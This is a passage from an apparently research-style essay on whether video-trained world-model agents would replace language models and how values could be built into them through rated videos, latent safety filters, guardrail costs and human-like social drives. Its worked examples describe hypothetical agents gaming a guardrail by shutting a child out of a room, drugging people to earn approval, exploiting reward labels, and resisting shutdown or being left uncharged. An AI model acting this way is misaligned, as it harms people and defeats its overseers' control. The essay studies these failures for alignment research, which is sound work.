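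Even if world-model agents displaced language models, it is hard to see why their developers would leave out text. By LeCun's latest figures, all publicly available text comes to about 100 TB. At the data rate he gives for the optic nerves, V-JEPA 2's million hours of video would be 7,200 TB. Adding all the text would increase that collection by about 1.4% and give the developer most of recorded science, law and history.

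Text also helps with reinforcement learning. *The sample efficiency black hole* points out that reinforcement can only strengthen a correct solution if the model already has some chance of producing it. Pretraining on human text provides that chance for an enormous range of tasks, while an agent without any pretraining might search for a very long time before getting its first reward.

Go is the best precedent for discarding human data. Longterm Wiki's *World Models + Planning* lists AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself and beat an earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, by 100 games to 0. Human games had limited the earlier program. But Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and an unambiguous winner, so the program could play millions of games and get reliable feedback from each. Few hospital or office jobs have such clear rules and outcomes or can be simulated so accurately.

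Developers can also adopt LeCun's methods without giving up text. *ER-JEPA* (2026) builds on an earlier method, LLM-JEPA, which trains a language model to predict both the next word and the representation of one text from another. A developer convinced that JEPAs learn better could add this second objective to an existing language model.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep language, because most people would rather tell a robot what to do than show it a picture of the finished task.

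Finally, language models may design their successors. Byrnes doubts this and expects them to remain a research tool like a search engine. He isn't sure he would care if he were wrong, because the danger would come after the change either way. He wrote this before the coding agents of 2026, and the comparison with a search engine already seems to understate what language models can do. The effect on D is ambiguous. Capable AI researchers would speed up the search for a successor, but a language model that could invent its own successor might already be among the agents that matter most for risk, and displacement would then come too late to count. The effect on R is probably negative, because a language model that built a new agent could easily supply its goals too, as Gemini did when SIMA 2 taught itself new games.

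### Surveys and published guesses

A survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 offers some evidence about D. It had 475 respondents, most of them academics. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence, 76% thought success unlikely or very unlikely. This gives only limited support for displacement, because "current approaches" covers much more than pretraining on text. A respondent who thought language models needed better memory, or a way to keep learning after release, could have given the same answer. The survey also predates most of the progress that METR measured, and its question specified no date.

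A Longterm Wiki page, last edited in January 2026, gives guesses for which kind of system will be dominant when AI becomes transformative: language models 40–55%, hybrids of language and world models 25–40%, a novel kind of system 10–20%, and world models 5–10%. Elsewhere the same page gives 5–15% for world models. It includes short reasons for these guesses but no method.

They can still be converted into D and R. If hybrids keep a language model at their core, D is the sum of the figures for world models and novel systems, or 15–30%. At the middle of each range, R is about a third and P is 7.5% if none of the novel systems would be text-light. If half of them would be, R is about two thirds and P is 15%. The result therefore depends on what "novel" means, which the page doesn't define.

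Neither the survey nor the wiki covers what a replacement would be trained on. A useful forecasting question would specify the year, the share of training data that is human text, and whether a language model supplies the agent's goals.

### A worked example

The values in the next table are illustrative and don't come from a survey. The low value of D, 5%, suits someone who expects the dangerous agents to arrive within a few years and to be language models. The high value, 50%, suits someone who thinks that LeCun or Byrnes is as likely as not to be right about the limits of language models and that those limits will show in time. For R, 10% reflects the view that developers will almost always keep something as cheap and useful as text, and 60% reflects the view that the next algorithm will learn from reward and planning and gain little from imitation.

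| | R = 10% | R = 30% | R = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D = 5%** | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| **D = 20%** | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| **D = 50%** | 5% | 15% | 30% |

The middle estimate is 6%. If R stays at 30%, moving D across its range raises the result tenfold, from 1.5% to 15%. If D stays at 20%, moving R across its range raises it sixfold, from 2% to 12%. The result in this example is therefore more sensitive to displacement than to R, and the difference grows if the ranges are widened to include Byrnes's view. Someone nearly as sure as he is might put D at 90% and R at 80%, which gives 72%.

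However, R deserves more attention than it usually gets. Debates about LeCun's ideas are mostly about whether language models will hit a limit, and people who become convinced that they will can easily assume that text-light agents must come next. If R is 10%, P is only 10% even if language models are certain to be displaced.

### Why the date matters

D depends on how long language models must stay ahead before the agents that matter most for risk arrive. Suppose, again for illustration, that each year brings a 2% chance that something else displaces them. D is then about 6% if those agents arrive in 3 years, 18% if they arrive in 10, and 40% if they arrive in 25. With R at 30%, changing only the arrival date from 3 to 25 years raises P from about 2% to 12%. People who expect dangerous AI very soon should therefore give text-light agents a low probability, unless they also think that displacement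 is close.

How researchers should respond also depends on when the agents are likely to arrive. If a 6% chance were concentrated in the next three years, researchers would have little time to learn anything useful. If it were spread over the 2040s, they could reasonably wait until they had seen what the agents looked like. Research done now has the most to offer if the agents arrive in roughly 5 to 15 years, the early part of the range Byrnes gives.

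Byrnes and the commenter also disagree about how much warning there would be. Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could do the training, so a count of large data centres would show nothing unusual. On that view, D could look negligible until shortly before displacement. The commenter expects a slower passage, with early versions that need huge amounts of computation and work alongside language models. Forecasters could then watch what developers combined and revise R while the agents were still weak.

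## Learning values from ratings, constraints and scenes instead of text

To support the tractability premise, early work on a substitute for the text prior should meet three conditions:

1. Researchers can try it on models that exist today.
2. They can measure whether it worked.
3. The result doesn't depend on details that are likely to change, such as which information an encoder keeps.

Methods that teach a system to avoid a particular visible outcome, such as a spill, already meet all three criteria. No learned method has yet produced a leaning as broad as the one a language model gets from text. Some methods also depend on text indirectly, because a language model supplies the labels.

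### Rating predicted futures

A generative world model outputs video, and people can rate video. Their ratings can train a reward model, much as they do for language models.

*ROBOALIGN-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to improve the world model itself. A model trained to reproduce footage can get nearly every pixel right and still be wrong about whether a robot's gripper is holding a cup. The team assembled 10,000 robot videos paired with instructions, including clips from video generators and deliberately degraded real recordings. Each video has a score out of 10, with 3 points for following the instruction, 2 for handling the object successfully, 2 for obeying physics, and 1 each for actions having the right results, consistency over time and realistic contact.

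They fine-tuned a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to give these scores. It was too slow to use while training the world model, so they trained a model about 80 times smaller to copy its scores. The smaller model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, which made the world model more likely to produce high-scoring predictions.

The world model's average score reached 8.52, compared with 7.74 for the best existing system. Some gain was almost guaranteed, because the larger judge gave these scores and the reward came from its copy. But a separate vision-language model and a small blinded study with human raters largely confirmed the ranking, so the improvement is probably real. The copy needed regular updates because the world model's videos kept drifting away from those the copy had learned from. When the team trained the copy only once, the final score was 8.09. A learned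 score for good behaviour would probably go out of date in the same way while an agent trained against it.

This training changed what the model predicts, but Wu and colleagues haven't yet shown that a robot acts better as a result. It might even act worse, because two of the ten points go to predictions in which the robot succeeds, and a planner needs to know when an action will fail. Yu and colleagues treat scores from automatic judges as weaker evidence than improvements in what an agent achieves, since predictive accuracy is often a poor guide to control.

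Chu and colleagues trained their judge of robot videos on simpler ratings. Four annotators with robotics experience answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of roughly 2,000 generated videos. One question was whether the video followed the instruction, and the other six concerned physics, such as whether objects passed through each other. The judge agreed with people on 73.7% of 1,400 ratings held out of training, compared with 71.1% for the best general-purpose model.

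The judge also worked on videos from unfamiliar models. When people compared two videos, it picked the one they preferred in 39 of 50 pairs from generators in its training data, and in 38 of 50 pairs from generators not in that data. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but this kind of result could still hold for later world models. Chu and colleagues leave using the judge in training to future work.

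None of the 13 criteria in the two studies concerns how anyone is treated. A video in which a robot knocks a child over could get full marks, as long as the robot finished its task and the child fell realistically. A team could easily add an eighth question to Chu and colleagues' list, such as whether anyone in the video looks frightened or hurt. Four people produced the original ratings, so a pilot would need few raters, and the researchers could measure success in the same way. The videos would be harder to get, because both studies used robots handling objects and today's simulators are poor at showing how people react to each other. Raters might have to start with real footage or acted scenes.

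The rated clips would stay useful longer than any reward model trained on them. A JEPA doesn't produce predicted video for people to rate, but developers could run the rated clips through its encoder and train a new reward model on the resulting states.

Both judges are fine-tuned vision-language models, so an agent trained on their scores would take its goals partly from text. Developers could avoid this by attaching a small network to a video encoder and training it on people's yes-or-no answers, though the scores might be less accurate.

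The judge's accuracy matters a great deal when a planner searches against its score. Suppose a planner finds ten harmful plans that are faster than every safe plan, and the judge misses a quarter of harmful plans, with independent mistakes. The chance it catches all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Chu and colleagues' judge disagreed with people on 26% of ratings, so this miss rate is plausible. Ratings that extend to new scenes and new generators can therefore still be too unreliable to be the only safeguard against harmful plans.

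### Labelling states to avoid

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter for robots that can work without a language model. The filter sits between a robot and whatever controls it, and replaces actions that would lead to a failure.

The filter needs camera images labelled as safe or failed, for example before and after sweets have spilled from a bag. A classifier ℓ learns to give a positive number to the encoder's state for a safe image and a negative number for a failed one. A second function, V, captures whether the robot can still avoid failure:

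V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

Here f is the world model, and maxₐ means the best result over all available actions. V is the worst value of ℓ that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose the household robot must stay at least half a metre from the child, so ℓ is its distance from the child in metres minus 0.5. It is heading straight for the child, and before it moves in each step, it can cut its speed by at most 1 metre per step.

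| Distance to the child | Speed, in metres per step | ℓ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 m | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 m | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 m | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows have the same ℓ, because the robot is equally far from the child in both. But at a speed of 2 it can't stop in time, so V is negative. At 2 metres it can still stop, though only if it brakes immediately.

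The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) checks the current observation together with the proposed action. In the example, such a filter would make the robot brake, because continuing at full speed from 2 metres leads to a negative V. Designers can make the filter intervene earlier by setting a safety threshold above zero, as in *When World Models Lie* (2026).

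Nobody can calculate V exactly for a real encoder, whose state may contain hundreds of numbers. Nakamura and colleagues approximated it by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions, so the robot could practise avoiding spills without causing new ones. They tested the method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a simulated arm that was allowed to push and tilt objects but not topple them, and a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles.

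The filter detected unsafe states with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms. It reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered controller trained by imitation. On the real arm, it corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled the sweets, and it still worked with bag colours and backgrounds that weren't in its training data.

In the simulations, the filter also did better than methods that add a penalty for failure to the cost function. That matters for the mug-carrying robot, which still rushed past the child when the penalty was too small. A filter doesn't trade the child's fright against speed, so it has no penalty weight to set wrong, though its classifier and threshold can still be wrong.

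This is the learned method that best meets the three conditions. It runs on existing world models, and researchers can measure it by counting failures. Nakamura and colleagues used two kinds of world model and argue that the method isn't tied to either. It doesn't need text, since the labels can be two sets of images.

The method extends to new ways of reaching a known bad outcome but not to new bad outcomes. A filter trained on spills will flag yanking the bag from below because that leads to a spill, even if nobody labelled yanking as dangerous. But it will let the robot shove a child aside to stop the sweets from spilling. The method also can't detect an outcome that leaves no trace in the encoder's state, so it can't tell a borrowed bicycle from a stolen one.

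*AnySafe* (2025) describes a more flexible version that lets the user pick any image as the constraint while the robot is running. The filter treats a state as a failure if its representation in the world model is close enough to that of the image. An operator could show it a picture of a crying child, but the filter might then reject states just because the room looks the same, and miss a different child crying in a different room.

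Data on harm to people is also hard to collect. The filter relies on the world model's predictions about the future, and the *Uncertainty-aware* experiments include a world model whose training data never show the robot entering the forbidden area, so its predictions there can't be trusted. Nakamura and colleagues accept that, even in theory, their method only ensures that a robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Researchers can spill sweets to teach a model about spills, but they can't record robots injuring children, so they would need simulations, dolls or footage of accidents.

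### Recognising norms in video

A system that recognised social norms in unfamiliar scenes wouldn't need a separate label for every harm. Researchers have built several tests of this ability, mostly for vision-language models.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about first-person video clips. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping yourself safe. The model must pick the most appropriate action from five options and then the best justification for it. Language models drafted the options, and two people checked each question. People got both parts right 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than 70% of the models' errors came from faulty reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25% from misreading the scene.

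The study also shows how much the models rely on language. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 22.1%, below the 25.3% it could have got by always choosing the same option, so the wording of the questions didn't give the answers away. But o3-mini, a reasoning model that saw only a written description of each scene, scored 41.5%, slightly more than GPT-4o scored with the video. Once another model had described the scene, much of the remaining work was the kind of reasoning that models learn largely from text.

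More recent tests don't suggest that a stronger language model is enough. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 8,000 questions about first-person clips, and for most questions the models saw only the video up to the moment of the question. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 0.726 out of 1 overall and 0.936 for identifying whom to attend to and what that person was looking at or pointing to. But no model got every part of a response right (whether to step in, what kind of action to take and which specific action) in more than 14.7% of cases.

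Even the best score, 14.7%, is about what a robot would get by never stepping in. Three of the models scored 14.4% on this measure and 0.126 on a separate measure of deciding whether to step in. A model that never stepped in would get exactly this pair of scores if staying out were right in 14.4% of cases.

Asking models to reason at length in words didn't reliably raise their scores. Of three models, one lost 6.4 points, one stayed level and one gained 2.9, and all three got worse at questions where the right answer was often to wait for more evidence. Models designed for continuous video did no better than ordinary vision-language models, but they also contain language models, so their scores are weak evidence about agents trained without text.

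Norms also differ between cultures, and somebody has to decide whose norms the labels express. In *VideoNorms* (2025), a model gets a clip from an American or Chinese show, a transcript and a norm, and must judge whether the people in the clip follow or break the norm. *NormViz* (2026) uses pairs of still images that differ in one culturally relevant detail, and even the best models did badly at judging both images in a pair correctly.

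Recognising a norm is different from acting on it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song et al., 2026) tested planners built on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on everyday tasks in 550 simulated scenes. Each task could be done politely or rudely, and the instructions didn't mention the norm. The planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. When the task involved a dirty dish, they reached the goal 64.7% of the time but never did the washing-up that the norm required.

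Zhao and colleagues then gave the Gemini 3 Pro planner different kinds of hints. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the planner reached the goal, followed the norm, or did both.

| Hint | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| The exact rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| Description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
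| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| Hint from a small model trained on pictures | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

Giving the planner general norms from a database made almost no difference, but describing the relevant facts tripled the rate at which it followed the norm. This suggests that the planner mostly failed to detect that a norm applied, and could choose the right action once it did. The comparison slightly overstates the value of seeing the facts, because people chose which ones to mention, and mentioning a dirty dish already points to the problem.

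This is mildly encouraging for text-light agents. The planners had presumably been trained on plenty of text about manners, but they still missed a dirty dish. A system trained on video might be better at noticing such things, and the small model that wrote hints from pictures shows that training on scenes can help. But that model started as a vision-language model and wrote its hints in words, so it is only indirect evidence about text-light agents.

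A more direct experiment is possible now. Assran and colleagues trained a small add-on network to predict a cook's next action from V-JEPA 2's representation. Researchers could train a similar network on clips that people have labelled as following or breaking a norm, then test it on kinds of norm left out of training. If a network trained on clips about queues and interruptions could recognise an invasion of privacy, video training would have supplied something more general than a list of rules, while failure would make the loss premise look stronger. The experiment would meet all three conditions, and people could label the clips without a language model, whereas Gemini drafted the labels in *VideoNorms* and people refined them.

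A recogniser could affect what an agent does by replacing the classifier ℓ in the safety filter. The filter would then steer the robot away from states that lead to a violation, though the recogniser's mistakes would carry over into V.

Another approach is to infer a reward from videos of people, by looking for the goals and scruples that best explain what they do. This needs no written labels, and a reward that captured why people slow down near children might apply in situations that no video shows. But many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A man who walks slowly past a child may be careful or tired, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Video also seldom shows what people decided not to do, and much of decency consists of holding back. Researchers can try this on existing footage and check whether the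 inferred reward predicts how people behave in new clips, but good predictions wouldn't prove that they had found the right motives.

### Predicting people as well as objects

In *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues argue that researchers have built models of physical things and models of social behaviour almost entirely separately. A physical model can predict how a car moves but not whether a stressed driver will ignore a norm and cut in. Models of social behaviour cover beliefs, relationships and group norms, but usually in text or in simple games with little physical detail. The team proposes a single world model in which intentions and physical events affect each other.

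Such a model could fill a gap that the other methods share. Raters need predicted videos in which people react realistically, and a safety filter needs a state that represents fright or distress. A world model in which pedestrians don't react when barged into provides neither.

However, the proposal does poorly on the three conditions as a research programme for today. Zhang and colleagues don't present a working model, and they list as obstacles the lack of data that records physical and social events together and the difficulty of evaluating a combined model. Researchers could still start by collecting recordings of people interacting, with notes on what each person wanted and how they felt. That data would be useful for almost any later design.

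The social half may also reintroduce text. Zhang and colleagues describe language models as powerful foundations for social world models because they can already predict preferences and conversations. An agent that used a language model only for such predictions would still count as text-light.

An agent with a good social world model could still lack a value prior, like the robot that predicted the child's fright and rushed anyway. It could also work out which lie a parent would believe, so researchers who improve social prediction would be wise to work on the cost function at the same time.

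## Designing motives into the agent: cost modules and social drives

Developers could write an agent's values directly into its cost function, as LeCun proposed in 2022, instead of learning them from rated or labelled examples. They could also try to copy the reward signals that make people care about one another. Either proposal supports the tractability premise only if someone knows what to write and can check whether it works.

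### LeCun's cost module

In slides for a talk, LeCun (2023) describes an agent with an actor that searches for actions, a cost module that computes the agent's "discomfort", and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the task.

The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that gives a single number for how bad a current or predicted state is. The critic is a trained network that predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain and pleasure, and the critic to the source of fear and elation, which involve anticipation. One simple way to add both to the planning formula is

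J = I(z₁) + I(z₂) + … + I(zₕ) + V(zₕ)

where I is the intrinsic cost and V is the critic's estimate of the cost after the last planned step. Suppose a robot with a nearly flat battery plans two steps ahead. Nothing bad happens within two steps, so I gives no warning. But a critic trained on earlier flat batteries makes V high, and the robot heads for its charger.

Byrnes lists LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Some concern the machine itself, such as overheating and low energy. Others would help it learn, such as curiosity. The social ones include enjoying people's company and praise, and finding their pain unpleasant.

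LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. But he also lets the configurator modulate it to produce different behaviour at different times. A safety term in the cost is therefore secure only if the configurator can't turn it down.

Meta AI also counts the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints as intrinsic cost. A guardrail can then be one more term in the sum:

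J = [C(z₁) + λ·G(z₁)] + … + [C(zₕ) + λ·G(zₕ)]

G is 0 when a state satisfies the constraint and 1 when it doesn't, and λ is a large penalty. A stricter planner would discard any sequence in which G is ever 1.

### A guardrail that the robot obeys

Suppose the household robot has to carry its mug to a sink 6 metres away, in a room where a child is playing. In each step, it can walk 1 metre, rush 2 metres, or push the child into the hall and shut the door. C is the distance left to the sink. The designers don't want the robot to frighten or hurt the child, so they write a guardrail against rushing while a child is in the room, with λ = 100. The robot plans four steps ahead.

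| Candidate sequence | Predicted distance left | Steps that break the guardrail | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush three times, then wait | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 3 | 306 |
| Walk four times | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Shut the child out, then rush three times | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0 | 12 |

The robot shuts the child out. Its world model may correctly predict that the child will cry in the hall, but no term in its cost function penalizes crying. Raising λ doesn't help because the chosen plan never breaks the guardrail, so a stricter planner would choose it too.

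The same robot behaves well if it plans only two steps ahead, because walking then costs 9 and shutting the child out costs 10. At three steps, both plans cost 12. The robot could therefore pass a safety test and then start shutting children out after an upgrade whose only effect was to let it plan further ahead.

The designers could add a second guardrail against shutting children out, but the search would move to the plan with the next-lowest cost, such as luring the child away with something dangerous to play with. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. How serious it is depends on how much the agent can do. LeCun treats AI safety as an engineering problem, like making cars and aircraft safe, and that seems reasonable for a robot arm in a factory cage. The arm has few ways to cause harm, and a limit on speed and force prevents most of them. A robot that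 can open doors, move objects and talk to people could cause harm in far more ways than its designers can list.

The launch statement of AMI Labs, LeCun's start-up, describes agents that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails" (reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs*, 2026). The company says it will develop applications where controllability and safety matter, such as industrial process control and healthcare. It doesn't explain there why planning under guardrails would make an agent controllable, and it reports no test. The latent safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues tested is related, but it learns its constraint from labelled images, and their results concern known failures like spilled sweets.

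A direct test would be to give a planner a written rule as a guardrail, then lengthen its plans and widen its search. People who didn't know the rule would judge whether each plan was acceptable. The share of plans that followed the rule but were rejected by the judges would show how far the rule fell short of its purpose, and whether that gap grew as the planner improved.

### Byrnes's objections to the design

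Byrnes first objects that several of LeCun's drives work against human control. An agent whose cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to stop people from leaving it uncharged. It might charm them into recharging it, or find a way to recharge itself without asking. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Leaving these drives out wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for learning and almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, also gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

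His second objection concerns the social drives. A programmer can write a cost for low energy because the robot has a battery gauge, but no gauge measures joy in a nearby person. The agent acquires anything like a concept of joy only through training, as a pattern among the numbers in its state, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to be fixed.

LeCun doesn't explain in his paper how to bridge this gap, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch footage from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby people feel joy, whether somebody is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. The developers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and put it inside the cost module.

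Byrnes's counterexample is an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they thank it deliriously for more. This AI could get perfect scores on all five ratings. Byrnes doesn't claim the agent would certainly do this, but he guesses that some failure of this kind would be pretty likely. Today's tabletop planners couldn't carry out such a plan, so the example matters mainly for much more capable agents. It shows the same weakness as the guardrail example, where the planner scored well in a way the designers hadn't considered.

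Two learned components have to work in unfamiliar situations. The frozen network must score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic must predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent's search makes both tasks harder because it selects whatever scores unusually well. In another of Byrnes's examples, an agent that likes videos of happy people starts editing videos itself and discovers that certain textures make the frozen network give extreme scores.

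A commenter points out that LeCun's cost module would read the world model's internal state instead of raw video. Byrnes accepts that this might make the frozen network generalise somewhat better, but thinks it would make labelling harder. A person can feel physically good and be distressed at the same time, and the right label might depend on which of these the agent's state represents at that moment.

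The internal state also changes as the agent learns, while the intrinsic cost doesn't. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem about JEPAs helps explain the difficulty, although it doesn't cover the JEPAs used as world models. Under its assumptions, training determines a representation only up to a rotation. Suppose two numbers in the state stand for fright and noise, and a frightened child in a quiet room gives (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, the same scene might give (−0.1, 0.9), the old pair rotated by 90 degrees. The distances between scenes haven't changed, so the new representation is just as useful for prediction. But a cost that uses the first number as its measure of fright would now treat the child as calm.

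Developers could freeze the encoder, as Meta did before training V-JEPA 2's robot planner, but then the agent couldn't form new concepts. Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggests changing the world model's higher levels slowly enough for people and their safety checks to keep up, perhaps hardly at all over five years. Few companies would accept that while their competitors updated their models every few months.

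Byrnes notes one advantage of the design for alignment researchers: it separates the world model from the critic, so they know where each is stored, what it does and how it updates. *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggests that an agent built this way might really pursue its cost if somebody worked out how to specify one. It also warns that simple choices, such as making human pain a cost, seem to lead to catastrophe in a sufficiently advanced system. A commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that the separation would stay clean, because the actor and the critic could each develop a specialised model of the world and some ability to plan.

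*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet these objections. The "might" in the title is warranted, because a modified design would still need a cost function that someone could defend.

### Copying the drives behind human kindness

Byrnes has spent years trying to find such a cost. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his view that the brain has a learning subsystem, which can learn almost anything, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies goals and rewards. In people, some combination of reward signals and experience can produce kindness. If researchers could identify those signals, they could write something similar for a machine, leaving out the parts of human nature they don't want.

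In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes focuses on two reward signals. Sympathy Reward is positive when you think a friend feels pleasure and negative when you think they are suffering. Approval Reward uses the same mechanism when the friend is thinking about you, and over time it produces pride and a wish to live up to a self-image. Both have hostile versions, in which it feels good when an enemy suffers or when you provoke one. Byrnes would leave those out, though he worries that an agent that never feels spite might simulate other people's feelings less well.

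Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward alone would lead back to the heroin drips, because it rewards pleasure however the agent brings it about. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the agent care about norms and other people's preferences. If sympathy is too weak it does nothing, and if it is too strong it overwhelms everything else, so he infers that some range in between should work. This is plausible but not certain, since an agent could go straight from ignoring people to drugging them as sympathy got stronger. He doesn't know what the right setting is.

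A drive for approval may not keep a powerful AI honest. People may be honest partly because they could get caught, and a sufficiently powerful AI might know that nobody could catch it. Byrnes rejects fear of getting caught as the explanation for his own honesty, because he hates being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and he readily tells people things that annoy them. He concludes that pride in honesty can survive a large difference in power, but only if it develops in the right way.

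Byrnes describes two routes by which someone might become a proud wine connoisseur. Their friends might admire connoisseurs, or they might love wine, come to admire others who know about it, and then take pride in being like them. He prefers the second route for AI. For an agent that learns mostly from people's approval, appearing honest could be easier to learn than being honest. An agent that dislikes confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in doing the same.

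Byrnes lists three things that an implementation would need.

1. The agent needs concepts of human emotions, with labels that code outside the learned model can read.
2. It has to use those concepts when it notices or thinks about people.
3. Those thoughts have to trigger the reward.

For the second and third, Byrnes's only ideas follow the human example. Developers would reward the agent for paying attention to people, have it watch large amounts of video, and let it talk to live people whose approval counts. Some of the parts exist, such as software that detects faces and speech. But nobody has a comprehensive model of human emotions, and he doesn't expect one soon.

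So far, the programme consists of hypotheses about brain circuits, explanations of everyday behaviour based on them, and ways to think about reward functions. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) says the neuroscience needs much more work, including maps of the brain's wiring and other experimental data, and that there is "no good solution" on the AI side. Byrnes's preferred plan is an AI that tries to understand the dangers of superintelligence and tells people what it finds. He writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives he can think of seem worse.

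Human kindness also doesn't guarantee that an agent with similar drives would be kind. Byrnes concedes that a person might need to grow up in a human body, among other people and at human speed, to become kind. People also vary a great deal. Byrnes thinks differences in the strength of innate drives explain much of why some people are kinder or more honest than others, so he plans to study personality differences next.

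A commenter on the July notes proposes making the agent averse to risk, a motive that needs no human concepts. Suppose the value an agent places on money can never exceed 1, and $1,000 already gives it 0.9. The agent would prefer a certain $1,000 to a 50% chance of ruling the world, because that chance is worth at most 0.5 to it. Developers could then buy its cooperation cheaply, whatever else it wanted.

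Byrnes replies that this fails when the agent's task is to stop somebody else's dangerous AI. In his example, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the agent gets nothing if it rebels and fails or if it gives honest advice and people don't follow it. Honest advice is then the better choice only if people are more than 50% likely to follow it. The commenter disputes his assumptions about the odds. Risk aversion would also not have helped the child in the hall, because the robot's plan involved no gamble.

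### Pointing the cost at a learned concept

Researchers could look for the concepts they need inside the trained world model. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that understanding an AI's world model completely would be enough to align it, even if its plans and values remained opaque. The essay gives two reasons to think this is feasible. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners tend to arrive at the same useful concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organised. And since many parts of an AI have to draw on its world model, that model should store information in a consistent format that researchers could learn to read.

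Once researchers had found a concept, they could adjust the AI to pursue it, train a new policy on the extracted world model, or write a search over that model by hand. LeCun's planner is already a hand-written search over a learned model, so the missing part of his design is the target.

Researchers could look for fright, for example, in four steps.

1. Record pairs of clips that match as closely as possible, except that someone is frightened in one and calm in the other.
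2. Run the clips through the encoder and fit a simple function that separates the two sets of states.
3. Change the state along the direction the function has found, and check whether the model's predictions change as they should, for instance by having the person back away.
4. Add the function to the cost, and see whether the planner avoids frightening people in new scenes.

The second step is close to training the classifier in a latent safety filter. The third step goes further by testing whether the model itself uses the concept when it predicts what will happen. A function that had learned to recognise raised hands would probably fail this test.

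The evidence that concepts are stored so neatly is mixed. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model answered questions about the tower consistently with the change, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. The essay conjectures that more capable systems may have more unified world models. A video model may also lack some of the concepts that matter most. If it learned about consent only as far as that helped it predict the next frames, researchers may find very little representation of consent to point to.

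Researchers must also decide what the agent should do about a concept once they find it. An agent with a perfect concept of pleasure and a cost that rewarded only pleasure would still have a reason to set up the heroin drips. The essay expresses hope that researchers might find a concept of human values itself, but says people may be too inconsistent for one to exist. In that case, it suggests finding whatever concept stands for the way people work out their values and pointing the AI at that. Such a concept seems especially unlikely to appear in a model trained mostly on video, because people work out much of what they value by arguing in words.

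A good label would not stay good indefinitely either. In the July notes, Byrnes writes that if developers keep updating the agent from new labels, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the developers meant, and the agent will learn to exploit the mismatch. If they stop updating, the agent's understanding will change until the old labels no longer mean the same thing. He thinks both outcomes are bad and tentatively prefers to keep updating.

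### What researchers could try on existing models

The table applies the three tractability conditions to each approach.

| Approach | Can researchers try it today? | Can they measure success? | Would the result outlast today's designs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written guardrails | Yes | Yes, if people judge the plans | The rule would, but not the code that reads it from the state |
| Social drives | Only in toy worlds | Partly; a sincere motive is hard to tell from a feigned one | Perhaps, if later agents learn from reward in a similar way |
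| Costs that use learned concepts | Yes | Yes for the concept, much less so for the agent's motives | The clips and the method would, but not the located feature |

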